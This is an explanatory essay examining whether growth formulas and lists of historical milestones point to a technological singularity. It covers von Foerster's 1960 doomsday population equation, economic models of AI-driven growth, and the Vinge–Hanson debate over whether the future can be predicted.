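Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point where a function behaves much more erratically than at a pole. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero. As x approaches zero, the function grows toward infinity from the positive side and shrinks toward zero from the negative side. It is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. If x can be complex, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value within any region around zero, however small. This would be a good metaphor for a point where prediction fails,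 and both Ulam and von Neumann knew the mathematics. But Ulam may simply have meant "fundamental" by "essential".

Physicists usually take an infinity as a sign that they have pushed a theory too far. Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, the Earth's pull above the ground quadruples whenever the distance to its centre halves. Extended all the way to the centre, this formula gives an infinite pull, but the real pull there is zero. The formula treats the Earth as if all its mass were at one point, which works only down to the surface, about 6,400 km from the centre. We can't work out from the formula where the surface is, and someone going down a mine shaft feels nothing unusual when passing it.

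General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinity, called a singularity, at the centre of a black hole, though most physicists expect that a quantum theory of gravity would remove it. The event horizon is the boundary from inside which no light can escape, and it would be about 3 km from the centre of a black hole with the mass of the Sun. Gravity is finite there, and someone crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. People who talk about a technological singularity often mean something more like a horizon than a singularity in the physicist's sense.

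Sandberg applies the physicists' reading to growth formulas. He thinks we should judge a formula by how well it fits the past and present, because an infinity in the future only shows that the formula must stop applying before then. He therefore criticises economists who rejected explosive equations for knowledge because they predict infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. The same objection would rule out Newton's law.

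But the same reasoning means the date isn't evidence that anything extraordinary will happen. Johansen and Sornette expect an abrupt change of regime near a singularity, and they may be right about particular cases. The formula alone can't show that they are, because growth could also depart from the curve gradually, before the predicted date. To know what comes next, we need to know what makes the formula fail, such as a shortage of land or a fall in birth rates.

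We may not even be able to tell whether the right formula has an infinity. Sandberg gives two equations that differ only in whether a logarithm is squared:

dX/dt = X(1 + ln X) and dX/dt = X(1 + (ln X)²).

The equation that gives the larger value early on can be the one that never becomes infinite. If X starts at 1, the first equation gives 5.6 at time 1 and the second gives 4.7. By time 1.5, the first has reached about 33 and the second about 1.3 million. The second becomes infinite at about time 1.57, while the first never does.

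### Explosive growth in economics

Economists distinguish two types of growth explosion: growth that keeps speeding up (Type I) and output that becomes infinite (Type II). Aghion and colleagues show how automation could cause either.

A Type I explosion occurs if machines do all the work of making goods and technology keeps improving at a steady rate g. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows at a rate of g + sA, where s is the share of output that people reinvest and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. With g = 2%, s = 20% and A = 0.3, growth is 8% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 14%, and after another 35 years it is 26%.

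If machines also do all the research, the result can be Type II, provided that existing ideas still help find new ones. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might escape the burden of knowledge because it could learn far more than a person can. But it would still face a dwindling supply of easy discoveries, which they compare to sending better fishermen to the same pond.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) requires only that growth exceed 20% a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years. By this definition, growth that jumped to 25% and stayed there forever would be a singularity, although it would be neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion.

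In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with "information capital", such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, cheap computing takes over a growing share of production and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, and better computers eventually make almost no difference. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth took off after about 70 years, even though innovation never sped up. Wages also rose rapidly, while workers' share of income fell towards zero.

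He then looked for signs of such a takeoff in US data:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
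| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, though the share of computer hardware has recently fallen |
| Unmeasured improvements in computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No, not across a broad range of industries |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend in the actual share since 2000 in a straight line and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away.

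He called this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise". If his model is right, extending a straight line may well give too late a date, because faster capital growth would also raise capital's share of income faster. His data end around 2015, before today's AI systems. They are good evidence that the economy hadn't begun to take off by then, but much weaker evidence about 2100. They also provide little evidence about the other claims. Sandberg notes that historical growth data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a horizon, since either could begin with a machine not yet built.

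### Can anyone see past the horizon?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the singularity was a point where "our old models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the discussion then continued on an email list for two weeks.

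Several of them disputed the claim that the future would be unknowable. Vinge had written that we would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already study minds very different from their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if we couldn't know anything about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't tell which actions would help.

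The physicist Michael Nielsen made perhaps the most damaging objection, which is that we can predict something without being certain about it, by ruling out some futures or judging some to be more likely than others. We have good reasons from physics to think that no machine, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems can't be solved efficiently, even by a smarter machine.

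If we know a superior mind's goal and how capable it is, we may also be able to predict the result without being able to predict the steps. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong horizon claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He writes that we would have to play at its level to know where it would move. That is true, but anyone could have predicted that it would beat an ordinary club player.

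These objections refute the claim that nothing can be known, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. Knowing that nobody will send signals faster than light doesn't tell us whether there will still be countries or jobs. Nielsen himself wasn't sure we could say much about future political and economic institutions. The chess argument also works only if we know the machine's goals. Even a real black hole is only partly hidden, because people outside it can measure its mass and spin but can't see what is happening inside.

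Vinge answered by reducing his position to two claims. A few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that intelligence would bring advances that were "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger claim but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. He had also come to take more seriously the less mysterious possibility that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have far better intuition, because much more would be going on beneath it. He thought people could imagine such a mind fairly well. He agreed that they should try, since in a slow transition it would be "a matter of life and death".

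Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". But he later complained, in a message quoted by Michael Lorrey (1998), that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because Vinge had made his claim easier to defend by weakening it. But the claim still has content, because it would be wrong if superhuman machines arrived and people found the results no harder to understand than those of electricity.

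Vinge also denied that anything would become infinite, although Aghion and colleagues later read his 1993 essay as predicting a Type II explosion. Vinge thought the word's greatest weakness was probably that it suggests infinity. He had borrowed it from general relativity to mean the point where a smooth, simple model fails and we need a more complicated one. Physicists usually interpret an infinity the same way.

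"Horizon" might then seem the better word, and Kurzweil has said he means a horizon. Vinge gave two reasons for not using it. First, people have adapted to earlier technological horizons, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, the word suggests that the same people travel further, and he doubted that whoever came out of such a change would still be "us". He still held this view in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

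Others doubted that the transition would be so fast. Max More, another of the commenters, expected superhuman machines eventually but thought they would need money, experiments and people's cooperation, all of which take time, so he predicted a surge instead of a singularity. Vinge thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped it would be slow because that would be much safer.

### The comparison with religion

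Critics often compare the singularity to religious prophecies of the end of the world, and the two do resemble each other. In some versions of the singularity, a single event will soon end ordinary history, and superior beings may then abolish death. Damien Broderick, who wrote a book about the singularity, regretted that the predicted dates were so close to those "proposed by the superstitious".

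Vinge took the comparison seriously. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also noticed that many successful ideologies have both promised that something is good and claimed that it is inevitable, whether or not either was true.

This helps explain why the word appeals to people, and it gives those who want a singularity good reason to check their arguments and dates more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and their dreams had no bearing on whether a wing could lift a person. Yudkowsky dismisses "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of the singularity with no thesis behind it. Whether machines can keep designing better machines depends on how quickly the design work gets harder, which people's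 hopes don't affect.

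## Did the long record of population and output point to a date?

Estimates of world population go back thousands of years, so population is the best-known test of hyperbolic growth. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a formula to about two thousand years of these estimates. Under the formula, population would become infinite in late 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave the date as Friday, 13 November.

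### The doomsday equation

The usual population model was the logistic curve, in which growth slows as a population gets denser because its members compete more for food and predators catch them more easily. The curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. If the coalitions grow to include everybody, humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature, and extra people can make life easier for everyone.

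They expressed this by letting the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where a₀, k and K are constants and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. They found 24 separate estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to population, at roughly half a percentage point for each billion people. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the end date.

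Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date an error of 5.5 years. This error covers only the scatter of the estimates and assumes that population will keep following a curve of this kind. Even the past data allow other dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online account of the model, gives an example with k = 1.17 and an end date around 2100 that also fits the data reasonably well.

To show that its date was stable, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. None of them had world population figures, so the calculation uses later estimates of population up to their time. The errors shrink mostly because the date gets closer. Charlemagne and Elizabeth would each have been wrong by about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon by about a seventh.

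Von Foerster and colleagues also pointed out that they were extending the record by only 4%. That is true in years, but the population in their formula doubles about five times in the previous two thousand years and infinitely many times during that extension.

The formula also gives strange results when run backwards, as they cheerfully admitted. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

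Population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that technology had always kept food supply in step with population growth and would do so for at least three more generations. Their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

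### What happened instead

The date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The table compares the formula with rounded UN estimates.

| Start of year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
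| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For three decades, the formula's main error was predicting too few people. Umpleby, a specialist in cybernetics, reported this in a 1987 *Science* article, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date.

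But by then, the formula had been failing for almost twenty years. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and was just under 2% a year in 1975, close to the formula's rate. In 1993 it was about 1.5%, half the formula's rate. The totals still agreed, which hid the change, because population had been above the formula's curve and the curve took time to catch up.

The formula's 5.5-year margin runs until 2032, but population growth is already far too slow for the formula to hold. At 8.3 billion people, the formula requires growth of about 4.5% a year, and the actual rate is below 1%.

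It was still a better guide for a while than the models that assumed a ceiling. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of limits to human population, and that the population passed each one without slowing down.

### Did they mean it?

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the precise day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its error of 5.5 years is too large to single out a day. Cohen's more important criticism is that the formula did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

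The historian Alan MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that an early version of the article had people choking to death instead of being squeezed, and that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, kept up the act in public. When *Science* sent him a joking letter about the article, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) also describes a letter from a Canadian woman who wanted safe birth control and the right to decide how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed completely.

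Javier Birchenall's article in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), describes the originality, successes and eventual failure of von Foerster's model. In a response, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) agrees with this account but thinks Birchenall missed the humour. Rocha writes that he discussed the original doomsday article with von Foerster, and that von Foerster meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way to get people to do something about population growth.

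Von Foerster seems to have been joking about the day and serious about the rest. It is harder to accept Rocha's further suggestion that von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts. The 1960 article states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and proposes that people deliberately control their numbers. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) reports that the birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, which is about what von Foerster and colleagues asked for. It fell mostly because families chose to have fewer children, not because of a peoplo-stat.

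### From people to ideas to food to people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer explained how a larger coalition makes life easier, which von Foerster and colleagues had not done in any detail. He started from Malthus's view that the food supply limits population. If a better plough lets the same land feed twice as many people, more children survive, and the population grows until there is no more food per person than before. Population therefore keeps pace with technology.

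Kremer then added that more people have more ideas. A plough design is as useful to a million farmers as to one, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. This is the idea production function with a and p both equal to 1. Combining the two steps gives

ideas → food → people → more ideas,

and a growth rate proportional to population. That is almost exactly the equation of 1960.

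Kremer compared this with estimates going back to one million BC. Until the 20th century, population did tend to grow faster when it was larger, again by about half a percentage point per billion people. But this is fairly weak support for his explanation. Population and its growth rate both rose over time, so anything else that sped up growth would have produced the same pattern.

His comparison of isolated regions is a better test. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated people who had previously had similar technology. If Kremer was right, the regions with more land, which could support more people, should have advanced faster and become more densely populated. These are his figures for about 1500, just as European ships were reconnecting the world, with land areas rounded:

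| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The technology follows the same order. People in the Old World had ocean-going ships and guns, while the largest American societies had cities and farming but few metal tools. Australians were foragers with a larger toolkit than the Tasmanians had. On Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, the population had died out thousands of years earlier.

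Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 tries. But other things besides population increase with land area. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had a head start because it had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. That predicts much the same ranking at the top, and Kremer's comparison can't separate the two explanations. The densities also fit less well at the bottom, since Tasmania may have been more crowded than Australia. Australia's deserts could explain this, but if so, land area isn't a very good measure of how many people a region could support.

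### A date from economic output

World output is population times output per person, so it could keep accelerating after population growth slowed if incomes rose fast enough. David Roodman tested this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC.

Von Foerster fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated the scatter around it as error. Roodman's model included lasting random shocks, because a plague or a burst of invention affects output long afterwards. It therefore produced a range of possible futures. In the median future, output became infinite in 2047.

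In his fit, the growth rate rises by nearly half every time output doubles. If we ignore the shocks, an economy whose output would become infinite in 2047 should have been growing at nearly 7% a year in 2020. The world economy grew at about 3% a year in the decade before the pandemic. As with population, growth had fallen well below the curve's rate long before the end date.

Fits that include more recent data have tended to give later dates. Johansen and Sornette's 2001 fit, for instance, gave 2052, give or take ten years. The methods differ, so we shouldn't conclude much from the exact change, but a date that gets later as growth slows is not a very useful prediction.

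Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy might be unstable over the long run, not that output would become infinite. He noted that the economy could collapse instead of exploding, for example by exhausting natural resources. Instability is a reasonable worry, but his date is weak evidence of when to expect it.

### One hyperbola or several exponentials?

Robin Hanson fitted a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, the economy grew exponentially for a very long time, then changed to a much faster exponential, and later did so again:

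| Era | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 909 years |
| Industry | about 6.3 years |

The industrial growth rate in Hanson's fit is about 11% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. He got this rate by treating the change to industry as still incomplete. In later work he used a doubling time of about 15 years, which is close to the pace of growth in the mid-20th century.

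The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another era brought a similar jump from the current 6.3-year doubling time, the economy would double every one or two weeks. But two jumps are very little evidence for predicting a third, and the pattern gives no reason why a third has to happen.

Unlike a hyperbola, a series of exponentials has no end date, but the two can be almost impossible to tell apart in past data. An economy might have a farming sector of size 100, growing by 0.1% a year, and an industrial sector of size 1, growing by 2% a year. Total growth is barely above 0.1% at first, because nearly everything is farming, but it rises towards 2% as industry becomes a larger part of the total.

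Now fit a hyperbola to the total at years 0, 100 and 200:

| Year | Farming plus industry | Fitted hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 50 | 108 | 108 |
| 100 | 118 | 118 |
| 150 | 136 | 135 |
| 200 | 177 | 177 |
| 220 | 206 | 245 |
| 229 | 223 | past infinity |
| 300 | 538 | no value |

For two hundred years, the hyperbola and the real economy's curve stay within about 2% of each other. The hyperbola becomes infinite in year 228, when the real economy is growing by less than 1% a year, and the economy's growth will never exceed 2%. An economic historian with perfect figures up to year 200 might notice the difference, but nobody could with the figures we have for most of history.

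### How much of the early record is guesswork?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that population figures for most of history are largely guesses, because hardly anyone counted people. The output figures are worse, since scholars usually get them by multiplying a guess about population by a guess about income per person. The better data mainly show one large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, which could fit either a hyperbola or a single change from slow to fast growth.

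The US Census Bureau's compilation of published estimates puts world population at 170–400 million in year 1 and 425–540 million in 1500. Average growth between those dates could therefore have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.08% a year, compared with about 0.03% to 0.06% over the ten thousand years before year 1. So growth may have sped up after year 1 or almost stopped.

Other evidence counts against a smooth acceleration. In 2016 Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from different periods as a guide to population. They found that early farming societies grew at about 0.04% a year, the same rate as foragers living at the time. *Global population*, a later analysis of estimates covering the past 12,000 years, found that the growth rate sometimes fell and that the pattern of growth changed around the start of farming and the fall of the Roman Empire. It uses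 the same doubtful figures, though, so some of those changes may not be real.

One reply to Garfinkel doesn't depend on early figures. If population had grown by 1% a year for the past two thousand years, it would have multiplied by more than 400 million, and fewer than 20 people would have been alive at the start. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history than it was in the 20th century.

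Another argument for the hyperbola is that Kremer's loop explains why growth sped up, while a list of eras only describes it. Slow centuries need not count against the loop, because Roodman's model allows for plagues and other setbacks, but allowing for long slow periods also makes the model harder to test. The loop could also have been real without being the main cause of the Industrial Revolution.

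Garfinkel's objection therefore does not cast doubt on the acceleration itself, but it removes most of the evidence that the acceleration followed one particular curve. Predicting an end date depends on having the right curve.

### Fewer births break the loop

Whatever caused the earlier acceleration, Kremer's loop no longer works as he described it. More food and higher incomes used to lead to more surviving children. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, so population grows very quickly, but later birth rates fall too. Around 1960, women had about five children on average. The average was 3.3 in 1990 and is now 2.3, according to IISD, a sustainability research institute.

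This also helps explain why 1960 was such a misleading time to fit the curve. Some of the rapid growth of the previous decades came from death rates falling while birth rates stayed high. Growth speeds up as the gap between the two widens, but the gap can't widen forever.

*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* dates the change to about 1966, when the population was roughly 3 billion. Since then, the growth rate has fallen roughly in a straight line as population has risen, as in a logistic curve. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

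Technology can keep improving for some time after population stops growing, because countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers. Many talented people still have little chance to do research. Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reports that the economist Andrew Scott found no reduction in GDP from lower birth rates. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers depends on population again.

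If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, technology may eventually level off. Suppose researchers improve technology by 2% in the first year, and their number then falls by 1% a year. If past ideas make research neither easier nor harder (p = 0), each year's addition is 1% smaller than the last, and technology levels off at three times its starting level. *Long-term population projections* describes futures in which today's population is a brief spike, so a long decline in the number of researchers is at least possible.

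### Could AI researchers restore it?

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (SSC Podcast, 2019) argues that AI could repair the broken step. People no longer respond to wealth by having more children, but if AI could do research, they could spend their wealth on more AIs to do it. The loop would then run from ideas to output to computers and back to ideas. It could also run much faster than the old one, because copying a program takes less time than raising a child. The essay credits most of its ideas to Paul Christiano.

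Whether this loop is explosive depends partly on what else AI can do. If it can do research but people still have to do most other work, the number of AI researchers might rise only in proportion to the level of technology, A. Growth would then slow down if p = −1.5, the pessimistic value from the evidence on research productivity.

The result changes if machines can do all the work, including building more machines. The number of machines then grows at a rate of sA, where s now includes both how much output people reinvest and how productive the machines are. With a = 1, technology eventually grows at a rate of

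sA/(2 − p).

For p = −1.5, this is sA/3.5. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A, so growth is hyperbolic. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

That calculation leaves out land, energy and every other input that machines can't make more of. It also holds only if AI does every necessary task. If people still have to do even one slow step of the research, that step limits the speed of the whole process, just as the time needed to build things would limit a firm even if its thinking were infinitely fast.

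Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti based *Past Automation and Future A.I.* on this bottleneck. They found that in the United States, machines' productivity had improved at least five percentage points a year faster than that of the people they worked with, so automation had helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. They then built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth in the model speeds up slowly. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060.

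The past gives some support to those who expect growth to accelerate slowly, since computers have become enormously faster without making the whole economy grow faster. But their forecast depends on people continuing to do some essential tasks, and on machines taking over the others at about the same pace as in the past. If AI learned to do the remaining tasks within a few years, including the physical ones, people would no longer limit growth, though energy or materials might. We can't use two thousand years of population and output to predict how soon that will happen, because people did the research throughout that period.

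## Do lists of historical milestones show acceleration?

Population and output reflect technology only indirectly. A more direct approach is to list the major turning points in the history of life and technology and see whether the gaps between them shrink. Kurzweil published the best-known graph of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book. It runs from early life to the computer and shows events coming faster and faster over billions of years.

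Each point on a milestone chart stands for one event. Its position across the page gives the number of years since the event, and its height gives the number of years from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, because the gaps range from billions of years to a few decades. These events come from a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil also plotted:

| Event | Years before 2000 | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of the time before 2000 |
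|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Transistor and structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The gap is usually somewhat more than half the time between the event and 2000. An event a tenth as far from 2000 therefore has a gap about a tenth as long, and the points lie close to a straight line.

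Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, points out that this pattern is hyperbolic, though Kurzweil calls it exponential. Each gap is roughly half the time left before some date, like the doubling times in the earlier hyperbolic example. Korotayev fitted both kinds of curve to Modis's dates and compared their R², the share of the variation a curve accounts for. R² was 0.28 for the exponential and 0.999 for the hyperbola.

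### Making a list

Modis took 302 events from 15 timelines and reduced them to 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent. He also acknowledges that one consisted of his own guesses, one had no dates until he added them, and another was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class.

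He dated each milestone by averaging the dates of a cluster of events, which produced some odd results. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, but his list puts it at 55 million. In one version of the list, agriculture began 19,200 years ago and people learned to start fires 11,000 years ago, while another version swaps the two dates. The swap doesn't change the curve, which depends only on the dates.

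Modis found the clusters by sorting events into time bins that get wider further back, which could produce some of the pattern by itself. If each bin covers twice as many years as the one after it and supplies one milestone, the milestones will be about evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, whatever happened in history. Modis based the bins on the clusters, so the bins didn't completely determine the result, but they probably made it more regular.

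He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If importance is equal, halving the time until the next milestone doubles the change attributed to an event, even if nobody has measured what the event changed.

Modis doesn't expect a singularity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the amount of change per milestone. With the exponential, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and change would become infinite soon afterwards. With the logistic curve, in which change per milestone peaks and then declines, they would come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In 2012 he could see no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential predicted for 2009.

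Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one. His new list has 14 milestones, starting with the control of fire, which he now places 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. One of its sources is a list of 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. He expects the milestone after AI around 2050–2052. Because AI arrived sooner than he had forecast, the internet now counts as a larger change under his definition than it did before.

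### Fitting a date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both lists. If y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date, the results are approximately

Modis: y = 2.054/(2029 − t), with an R² of 0.9989;

Panov: y = 1.886/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991.

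In 1829, for example, the first formula gives about one milestone per century. Korotayev thinks the curves indicate a turning point after which progress slows down, and he doesn't expect the rate to become infinite in the 2020s. He thinks the slowdown began a few decades before the predicted dates, as the slowdown in population growth did.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the end of the list, so older events can have much longer gaps. If every gap were chosen at random, from 10% to 90% of the time remaining before the present, a list of 27 events would still typically have an R² of about 0.99, because the ages cover so many powers of ten. Korotayev's fits are better than that, so the real lists are more regular than random ones, but this may be because the people who compile them avoid putting two events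 close together or leaving very long gaps.

The dates also depend on very few events. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2000 changes the time between the printing press and the singularity by only about 5%, and the change is even smaller for earlier events. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 followed by one in the 1990s, 41 or 45 years later. If each gap is half the time remaining when it begins, those gaps alone would put the singularity between 2032 and 2040. Adding AI in 2023, 28 years after the internet in 1995, would move it to 2051.

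In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted a combinatorial model in which each new milestone speeds up the arrival of later ones by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 67% for Modis's list and 84% for Panov's. Their fits put the singularity at 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. However, they counted Modis's dates back from 2020, while he had counted from 2000, so 2058 should be about 2038.

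Bellina and colleagues warn that such dates depend strongly on where the data end. They also found that the singularity disappears if their model has milestones arrive one at a time instead of continuously. With the 20-year error corrected, this version puts the next milestones around 2025 and 2045. The first is close to Modis's date for AI, but one approximate match is weak evidence when the person compiling the list decides what counts as a milestone.

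### Do people just remember recent events better?

The gaps between milestones on a list can shrink even if events happen at a steady rate. Suppose one important event happens every year, and the chance that people still consider it a milestone is inversely proportional to its age. The 100 events from between 100 and 200 years ago might each have an average chance of 1%, so about one makes the list. The 1,000 events from between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago would then each have an average chance of 0.1%, so about one of those makes it too. The list has about one event for every doubling of age, so the gaps get shorter toward the present.

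Such a list might contain events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, and if they keep halving, they converge on the present. Someone who chose events in the same way in 1800 would find that history converged on 1800:

| Years before the list | List made in 2000 | List made in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000 | 800 |
| 500 | 1500 | 1300 |
| 250 | 1750 | 1550 |
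| 125 | 1875 | 1675 |
| Gaps converge on | 2000 | 1800 |

The example even follows Korotayev's kind of formula. The first gap starts 1,000 years ago and lasts 500 years, so the rate is one event per 500 years, or 2/1,000 per year. The rate for the next gap is 2/500, and so on. For the list made in 2000, the formula is y = 2/(2000 − t), which differs from his formulas mainly in the date.

If memory were the whole explanation, the fitted date should be close to when people made the lists. Modis and Panov made theirs in the early 2000s, so 2027 and 2029 are about 25 years late. But compilers may hesitate to call something a milestone when it is only a few years old, which would lengthen the last gap and make the fitted date later. The difference is therefore weak evidence against the memory explanation.

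The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar argument in 2006, after finding an apparent convergence himself. He took 2040 as the end point and counted back in human lifetimes of 80 years. Major events seemed to fall 512 lifetimes before 2040, then 256, 128 and so on, to within about 10%. They included the spread of modern humans from Africa, the bow and arrow, agriculture and writing. He warned that, because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the end point, he might have noticed events that fitted and ignored others.

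He then imagined a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to zero in 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies might give equal space in memory to ever longer periods as they look further back. The last lifetime would get as much space as the two before it, and those two as much as the four before them.

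Modis had raised the same possibility about his own list. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people would have heard of either in a thousand years. He later answered that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that people should remember the major ones.

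This answers only half of the objection. People can make recent history look crowded by forgetting old events, but also by including too many recent ones. Modis also argues that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI immediately. That may be true, but people who overrate the events of their own time would also have judged them important immediately.

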